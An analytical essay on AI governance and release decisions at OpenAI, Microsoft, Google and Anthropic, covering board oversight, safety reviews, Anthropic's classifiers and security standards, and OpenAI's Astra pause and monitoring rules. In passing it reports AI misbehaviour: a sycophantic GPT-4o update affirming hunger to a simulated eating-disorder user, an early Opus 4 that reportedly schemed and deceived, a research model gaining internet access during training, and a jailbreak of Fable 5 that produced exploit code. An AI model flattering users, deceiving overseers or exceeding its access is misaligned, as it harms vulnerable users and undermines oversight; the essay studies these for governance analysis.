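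### The test of GPT-4 in India

OpenAI did have a rule for GPT-4. Microsoft, its largest investor, could put OpenAI's models into its own products, so the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). In an update for the British AI safety summit in November 2023, OpenAI said the board approves decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. GPT-4 was the first such model.

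Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022, through its search engine Bing, without the DSB's approval. The fullest account is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation in The New Yorker, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they found that the users didn't know what they were testing and that OpenAI had advised against the test.

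If that is right, the rule was clear and Microsoft knew about it, so the main problem was that Microsoft was unwilling to follow it. The case also shows a weakness of any joint safety body. Microsoft ran the search engine, and once it had a copy of the model, it could start a test without anyone else's help. The DSB could refuse approval, but it apparently had no technical way to prevent a release.

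Windows Central reports that Altman attended an OpenAI board meeting without mentioning the test, and also that OpenAI's lead counsel denied the allegations. Toner made a broader complaint in her 2024 interview. She said Altman had given the board inaccurate information on several occasions about the few formal safety processes the company had, so directors couldn't judge how well those processes worked.

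The test may have been fairly harmless. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified for Musk that the model didn't pose a huge risk but that skipping the review set a bad precedent, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her distinction seems right. Directors could have asked Microsoft to stop the test, or at least made sure that the next and more capable model went through the DSB, but only if they knew in time that someone had broken the rule.

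### Who said GPT-4 Turbo needed no review?

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She answered "No" when asked whether he was telling the truth, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026) adds that after speaking with Altman she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel.

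The claim had already reached the directors in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, with a section on what Altman had told Murati about Kwon's opinion. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

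Later accounts are no clearer on whether the review took place. The Piedmont Exedra reported that at the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked David Schizer, a paid expert on nonprofit governance, questions that assumed Altman had released the model without a safety review. That seems to conflict with Murati's account, in which she caught the problem and apparently had the model reviewed after all. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman's false statement was about a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. This probably combines two episodes, since the Indian test took place about a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out.

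Murati is the best witness to the narrower claim because she talked to both men. She now runs a competing company, so she has some interest in the outcome, but she said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". Altman denied the general charge. When Molo asked him under oath whether he had misled people in business, he said "I do not think so", according to DW.

Whichever account is right, an oral message was enough to put a safety review in doubt, and Murati had to find out whether the exemption existed. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by requiring whoever granted an exemption to put it in writing, sign it and send a copy to the DSB. A director could then have asked for the list of exemptions instead of deciding which executive to believe.

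### Why did the board dismiss Altman?

On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this hindered its ability to do its job (Fortune, 2023). The directors gave no examples publicly at the time. Toner later listed concerns about Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight and his manipulation of board processes, as well as complaints from two senior colleagues about his management. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

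The three episodes fit that explanation, but none was the sole cause. TechCrunch describes the Indian test as one of several red flags. Sutskever testified that he had thought about Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

The way the directors gathered their evidence shows that they could not rely much on ordinary briefings. The independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, had asked Sutskever for his memo. He sent it only to them, using a form of disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. Sutskever kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

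This bypassed the chief executive, but it left the directors with weaker evidence. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever suggested several other people for the directors to question, but doesn't know whether they did. He had not checked the claims with those people himself because it "didn't occur" to him. At his deposition, he said that second-hand knowledge can be useful but should lead to further investigation. He also called the process rushed, which he attributed to the directors' inexperience.

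The board complained of unreliable information, but it removed Altman partly because of claims it had not verified. When employees threatened to quit, the directors had no explanation they were ready to share, and Altman returned within days.

### What did WilmerHale conclude?

In December 2023, a committee of OpenAI's reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Sam Altman's dismissal. The lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, according to the summary OpenAI published the following March. They found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the previous board and Altman. It "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

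WilmerHale's finding and the later testimony linking the dismissal to skipped safety reviews can both be correct. The witnesses don't appear to claim that ChatGPT, GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo was too dangerous to release. They complain that the directors couldn't find out whether the company was following its own procedures. The directors could have lost confidence in what they were told about safety without believing that any particular product was unsafe.

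Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by the time the review ended, told reporters it was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop (2024). "Simply" understates the problem, because directors who can't trust the chief executive can't oversee safety. Schizer made a similar point at the trial. Asked by Molo to assume certain facts, he said a board could not accept a false statement about a safety review even if the model turned out to be safe.

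WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement of 17 November accurately recounted its reasons for removing Altman, so the directors did believe that he had not been candid. OpenAI's published summary contains no finding on whether they were right and does not mention the DSB.

Outsiders can't look it up, because OpenAI released only the summary. A full report may not even exist. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted one, but *Sam Altman and OpenAI*, an anonymous digest of The New Yorker's investigation, says there were only oral briefings. The digest is weak evidence on its own, but OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings and no written report.

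WilmerHale criticised the former directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. This criticism is harder to answer, and Sutskever's later testimony supports it. A hearing would have given Altman time to organise against the directors, which they evidently feared, but it would also have let them find out which of the claims were well founded.

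OpenAI made some useful changes. When it released the summary, it also announced an anonymous hotline, so employees and contractors could report a skipped review without resorting to disappearing emails. Under its first safety framework, published a month after the dismissal, safety reports would go to the board as well as to executives, as Tong reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*. If that rule had been in force earlier, directors would have been entitled to the information that Toner says they never got, though they would still have depended on executives to send it.

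The trial did not settle who was telling the truth about what Altman told his directors on safety reviews, because the case was about OpenAI's change from its original form. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI had argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

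### GPT-4o and the week of testing

GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, was the first major model that OpenAI launched under its new framework. The review took place this time, but people dispute whether the staff had enough time to do it properly.

That July, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, had felt pressure to finish testing by a launch date that the company's leaders had already chosen. The team squeezed its tests into about a week. A person familiar with the launch complained to the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

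OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. A representative told the newspaper that the preparedness team had the full support of top executives. He had seen in April that time would be short, and had agreed with the executives that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He thought the tests were sufficient, but he didn't want to repeat the experience.

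The fallback deserves more credit than critics gave it, because with it a bad result would not have forced executives to choose between a dangerous launch and no launch. But it only helps if the tests find the problem, and hurried tests find fewer problems. In the earlier invented example, passing two tests lowered a model's chance of being dangerous to 0.065%, well below the company's limit of 0.2%. Suppose haste raises each test's miss rate from 10% to 30%. Of the 500 dangerous models in every 10,000, 45 would now pass both tests, along with the same 7,695 safe ones. A model that passed both would then have a 0.58% chance of being dangerous, nearly three times the limit.

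A director would see two clean results in either case, and wouldn't know the testing was rushed unless told in the briefing. OpenAI's framework doesn't appear to have set a minimum time for testing, so according to the published accounts, OpenAI followed its rule. The failure was partly in the rule, which let the launch date determine how much evidence was gathered, and partly in the executives, who were willing to use that freedom.

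A year later, some researchers inside OpenAI made a similar complaint, saying that it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that no law then obliged companies to tell the public what their models could do, and said "they're all in a rush". Shorter testing isn't always worse, since automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks, but laboratory studies still take time, as does expert work to learn what a new model can do.

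### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 raised a different question about when outsiders get to see the evidence. Google made the model available in late March and published a model card, a short document that includes safety results, about three weeks later. A fuller version followed at the end of April. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety.

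Google may have finished its tests before the launch and taken longer to write them up, so the delay doesn't show that the tests were late. OpenAI took almost three months to publish the system card for GPT-4o. But in the weeks before Google published its report, people were using the model and nobody outside the company could check whether the evidence had come before the decision to release it. A company that writes its report after a successful launch also knows which conclusion it needs to support.

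The label "experimental" is a weak reason for delaying a report. A company chooses the label itself, and a model can do the same harm with or without it if the same people have access. The rule would be harder to evade if it depended on the number of users or on how carefully the company had vetted them. The EU's code of practice now sets developers a deadline for reporting to officials, but they can still delay reporting to the public.

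### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT replied "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A few days later it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank review of its decision. The review shows more clearly than any other public document what the people behind a release knew when they approved it.

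| Evidence before launch | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Generally good | Not broad or deep enough to catch flattery |
| Safety evaluations | Nothing that blocked the launch | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version | Lacked the right measures to show flattery in enough detail |
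| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | Subjective, and nobody explicitly named flattery as the problem |

OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of this work had become a test that a model had to pass before launch. The uneasy testers mostly described a change in tone and style, which sounds like a matter of taste.

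The executives or managers who made the decision had good scores and happy users, but a few testers were uneasy. They had to decide whether to hold back an update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and they chose to launch. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

The evidence for launch was weaker than it looked, for a reason that OpenAI only partly explained in its review. The update included a change to training that rewarded the model when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI concluded that this had probably made the model more agreeable, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. But the user trial also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model trained to earn them was likely to do well whether or not its answers were good for people. Only the expert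 testers offered a reasonably independent check.

OpenAI's first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That explanation applies equally to the training and the launch decision.

All three kinds of failure contributed. The rule was incomplete, because OpenAI had used its tests of problems such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to block launches. The information was poor, because nobody had measured flattery. Yet the decision-makers knew that experienced testers had doubts, and a short delay to find out why would have caused little disruption, since OpenAI expected the update to be so subtle that it hadn't announced it.

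OpenAI then changed its launch rule, promising to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release. It would act on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good" (A/B tests are the kind of user trial it had relied on). It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and, in some cases, let volunteers try the model first.

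The new rule would have given the testers a much better chance in April, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to block a release. If every remark that a model felt slightly off could do so, OpenAI would release almost nothing, so someone still has to decide which remarks to take seriously. One workable version would let any expert tester delay a launch for a few days, until someone has designed a test for the concern or answered it in writing.

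OpenAI also doesn't identify who made the decision. Its review uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board. The SSC's chair told Fortune (2025) that the committee can ask for a release to be delayed, but directors may never have heard of an update that the company considered minor. If they had received a summary of the evidence, it could truthfully have said that the tests were positive and that users liked the model. It could easily have left out the testers' unease, much as the Columbia slide put the size of the foam at the bottom.

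## What did Anthropic do when it could not rule out danger?

When Anthropic could not rule out danger, it usually released the model anyway, with stricter safeguards, a written risk assessment, or access for only a few customers. The best-known interruption, the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, came from the American government.

### The release of Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed a capability threshold called CBRN-3, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic compares what those people could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year.

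An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the threshold that the company's ordinary protections, known as ASL-2, were enough. But it had improved on some tests related to bioweapons, so Anthropic decided to give its next top model the stricter ASL-3 protections whether or not they proved necessary. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company did this because it wanted the protections ready before it might need them and expected to need practice running them.

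Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on several of these tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and its behaviour worried the experts who probed it. Some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. None of this proved that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help, and Anthropic was still studying the question at launch.

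Anthropic called its decision precautionary, but acknowledged in its announcement that its policy required the higher standard whenever it couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous. Anthropic did choose to start building the safeguards before it had the results, so an unclear result didn't force executives to either accept a long delay or break their own rule.

Anthropic based the safeguards on how it expected an attacker to use the model. Experts told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes a long time, often fails and would require many exchanges with the model. Anthropic was therefore most concerned about "universal" jailbreaks, which get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. It didn't aim to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

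The main defence is a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Staff sort possible uses of the model into prohibited, acceptable but close to prohibited, and clearly harmless. They generate artificial questions and answers from these categories and use them to train separate language models to recognise and block the harmful ones. These filters check Opus 4's inputs and outputs as people use it. Slower monitors look for anything the filters missed, and Anthropic pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks. When someone finds one, a language model writes many variations of it, and staff retrain the filters on those.

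Testers found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes. The threshold concerns four kinds of weapon, but at first the filters dealt only with biological ones. That may well have been the right priority, but a director told only that Opus 4 had "ASL-3 protections" wouldn't have known that the filters left out the other three.

The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any filters. Staff who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, though it described these limits as preliminary. In a hypothetical case where the weights take up one terabyte and only one gigabyte can leave each hour, stealing them would take about six weeks, which gives the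 company time to notice.

### Did Anthropic lower the bar?

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended its policy to narrow the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign state. The amendment excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defined as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The company no longer had to show that it could stop these people from stealing a model to meet ASL-3.

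Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the danger from novices with bioweapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It said the few employees capable of theft would add little to that risk. For models that automate AI research, it expected the danger to come mostly from the AI sabotaging work inside the company.

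Critics said Anthropic had weakened its security standard just before it had to meet it. Outsiders don't know how many employees can request access, and it could be a large share of the technical staff. The change may also weaken protection against criminal hackers, whom the standard still covers. Hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, and a company that couldn't stop the employee might not be able to stop a hacker using that account.

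Anthropic's argument is fairly convincing for bioweapons but weaker for AI research. Someone who stole a model that could do AI research could use it to build more dangerous models without Anthropic's safeguards. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic was failing the old standard, which it may have met with costly temporary measures. Anthropic could have removed much of the suspicion by stating when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and whether it met the old standard that day.

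Lovely criticised Anthropic for dropping a different commitment. In 2023, it had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4, its policy described the abilities that would require ASL-4, but not the detailed tests that would give warning of them. It is a little unfair to say that Anthropic dropped the commitment "quietly", because it recorded the decision in the policy's change log in March 2025. But it also announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections, and without tests fixed in advance, outsiders had to take its word for that.

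### The breaches it admitted

Anthropic had already relaxed some of its rules after failing to meet them. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortcomings, including the weak testing methods described earlier.

| What went wrong | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of tests three days late | Extended the interval between tests from three months to six |
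| Staff changed the tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of it required | Clarified the policy |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability | Began to track such gaps |
| Tests in one field were not designed to show a required sixfold safety margin | Replaced the fixed margin with informal forecasts |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and a delay of three days surely did. It also had good reasons for some of the changes. Staff had used the three days to improve the tests, and a deadline shouldn't encourage hurried testing. But only the tracking of gaps clearly required more of staff than before. If a company relaxes a rule whenever it fails to meet one, its compliance record will look good however it behaves.

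In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic committed to an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed its procedures. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves releases, had to report breaches to the board, but had to do so promptly only if they posed material risk. The officer therefore helped determine how soon directors heard about a breach, even when the officer's own decisions might be at fault.

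### When the research threshold became hard to rule out

The next threshold to cause problems was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Version 2.2 included an easier way to rule this out. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would conclude that it couldn't replace a researcher. But a model that passes this test may still be a poor researcher, so staff then have to judge directly whether it could do the researcher's job.

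When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it noted that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. It therefore promised to write sabotage risk reports for later frontier models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but again said that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

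A written risk assessment is useful here because it doesn't require a yes-or-no answer about the threshold. It can cover what harm a model could do if it turned against its developers, and what would stop it.

However, a strict reader of the policy might object that Anthropic should have treated Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold if it was struggling to rule that out. The practical difference may have been small. Treating the threshold as crossed would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already introduced, and an "affirmative case" that the risk was acceptable. A sabotage report addresses similar questions, but version 2.2 set no standard for it.

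The promise also left room for interpretation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 at first said it covered "all future models" that exceeded Opus 4.5. On 10 February the company corrected this to "all future frontier models", to match the promise's original wording. Its policy page adds that a model must "clearly" exceed Opus 4.5. The words "frontier" and "clearly" are reasonable, since a minor model doesn't need a long report, but they let the company decide which models get one.

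Two weeks later, Anthropic made written risk assessments central to version 3 of its policy. It explained that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

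Anthropic can apply safeguards to its own models when it cannot rule out danger, but it found that the same uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading governments and other companies to act.

### Why did Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of relying on safeguards and releasing it to the public. Quartz (2026) reported that the company made this decision because of cybersecurity concerns. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws can help attackers exploit them as well as help defenders fix them.

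Anthropic gave select companies around the world access to the model, according to Neowin's *Anthropic pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US export control order*. It provided this access through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, and later announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Each addition helps more defenders but also gives attackers another way to reach the model.

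Management probably chose the restriction, though it isn't clear whether the policy required it. In version 2.2, Anthropic set no threshold for hacking and committed only to study the subject and consider tiered access or phased releases. Amodei has also listed the delay among the sacrifices the company made for safety, which suggests it was voluntary.

A voluntary restriction can be as effective as a compulsory one while it lasts. But if the executives had decided to end it early, directors might have had no rule to cite against that decision.

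Anthropic used the time to test its defences on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. It released the model to everyone that month and planned to learn from the release how well its guardrails against cyberattacks worked, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Starting with the weaker model is sensible because guardrails that fail on it do less damage. The test can still mislead if attackers try less hard to get round the guardrails of a model that is less useful to them.

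### Who suspended Fable 5, and why?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

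The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have discussed the matter with officials, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

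Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people. It argued that new releases across the industry would essentially stop if the government applied that standard to everyone. Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find them, and that every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new.

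Anthropic's objection is strong for this particular jailbreak. Nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a government that demands one is in effect asking for zero risk. But officials had some reason to worry. The model behind Fable 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and within days researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Even if harmless, such a bypass can be a sign that a harmful one exists.

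Anthropic says it had prepared for such cases with a "safety margin". It sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a trick that gets slightly past the filters unlocks only those requests. Anthropic thinks this is all the Amazon technique did. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks ordinary coding requests more often.

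Tom's Hardware reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.

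Neither side had a rule for how severe a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily people can obtain it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately. It hasn't proposed a score at which a developer must withdraw a model, so the next dispute could go the same way.

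### Claude Opus 5.5 and the next threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in September 2026. The company treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the first of its chemical and biological thresholds but not the next, which concerns novel weapons.

The first decision was probably easier, because Anthropic had been running safeguards for that kind of risk since Opus 4, and assuming that a new model needed them added relatively little burden. The second required staff to conclude that the model was still below the threshold, in a field where the company had already called its evidence ambiguous.

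Anthropic had also revised the wording of the threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording may be stricter or looser than the old. After a change like this, staff could judge the next few models against both versions, so directors would see whether a model passed because of what it could do or because the company had rewritten the rule.

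### What did the board and the trust do?

Anthropic's policy is better evidence of what directors and trustees should have received in these cases than of what they did with it. The clearest case is the May 2025 amendment, which narrowed the security standard. The board has to approve changes to the policy, as a spokesperson pointed out when Lovely asked how firm the company's commitments were. If Anthropic followed that rule, the directors approved the amendment. Their reasons aren't public, and it isn't known whether anyone told them if the company met the old standard.

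The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) may have had less influence at the time than Anthropic had planned. TIME had reported that the trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Lovely pointed out that Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in May 2025.

The board and the trust were entitled to see the evidence on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 before release, but had no such guarantee for the later models. Even for Opus 4.6, it is uncertain whether directors read the sabotage report before the launch, because the policy didn't mention such reports. About six weeks before the suspension, the trust had gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic doesn't mention the board or the trust in either of its statements on Fable 5, so it is unclear from them whether the trustees considered using that power.

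A comment under Lovely's article quotes the evaluators at Apollo Research as advising against releasing an early version of Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. According to the commenter, Anthropic didn't hire Apollo again to test the final version. Anthropic may have fixed the problem and confirmed this with its own tests. But if the directors received Apollo's advice, they had good reason to ask that Apollo test the final version too.

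## Did OpenAI's rules work for the Astra models?

OpenAI's rules worked in part. The company acted before it had proof that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for hacking. It delayed the release, limited access to the model's most dangerous abilities, and later held back the next version. But version 2 of its Preparedness Framework also called for a halt in development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI hasn't shown that it fully halted development, or that it had specified those safeguards before it carried on. The rules were weakest for internal tests, where the July attack on Hugging Face began.

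### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August 2026 and announced it the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Customers began getting the model less than four weeks later.

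| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical ability in Astra, and pauses internal work on the model that doesn't meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra meets the Critical threshold and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
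| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra, with limits on its hacking abilities |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access during training, and OpenAI stops training its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and publishes guidelines on safety cases for training |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes the training |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a few vetted customers |
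| 18 November | OpenAI describes the safety reviews a model must pass between stages |
| By 1 December | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for common standards for all developers |

According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days. Instead of withholding the whole model, OpenAI restricted its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

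### Did OpenAI halt development?

Under version 2, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule out that it has. On that basis, the halt should have started by 7 August, not on 1 September, when the company confirmed its finding.

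From 7 August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluation met those controls, but a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. OpenAI was also running smaller-scale training to see how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The large training run it restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra.

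The two-week pause doesn't appear to have been the halt that version 2 required. It covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as if it were over, so it probably began by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety concerns. OpenAI later said that the pause followed the Hugging Face attack and gave it time to secure its training systems.

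There is a good argument for letting some work continue. Staff can't test safeguards without running the model, and further training can help a model stay within its limits. Astra already existed, so a complete stop would have left OpenAI with the same dangerous model and weaker protections. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) notes that the company prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved tasks to more secure systems.

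But version 2 contains no exception for small training runs or for work that meets stricter controls. Someone who read it in 2025 would have expected OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model, and Fortune understood the commitment the same way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases and OpenAI was pausing some work, but that "neither is stopping".

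OpenAI's best defence is that the halt lasts only until it has specified the safeguards. On 7 August it listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the weights. If that list was enough, the halt could have ended within a day. The order to halt would then achieve very little, because a company can list safeguards much faster than it can build them. Version 2 separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. That requirement would then be the real limit, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

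### Did a standard come first?

Version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to publish its Critical standard, so the company may have written one internally before proceeding. It published parts of one over several weeks. On 18 August it announced stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter separation from the internet and continuous security testing, with the strictest controls for Astra and for hacking-related work.

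It also said that its monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert indicated that a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to show that the alert was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

OpenAI published two broad requirements for a model like Astra on 1 September, four days after restarting the large run and two days before the release. Safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking well-protected critical systems with it, and rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI did not publish a limit on how often an attacker could succeed before it would consider the safeguards inadequate.

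OpenAI had expected, but not promised, to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The framework had not changed by September, when OpenAI's announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which advises on releases, had no published standard to apply to Critical models. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, apparently still without a revised framework. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated this model Critical too.

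Directors could settle much of this by asking for the document that specified the Critical standard and checking its date. If staff wrote it after 28 August, OpenAI restarted its largest run too early under its own rule.

### Was the evidence good enough for release?

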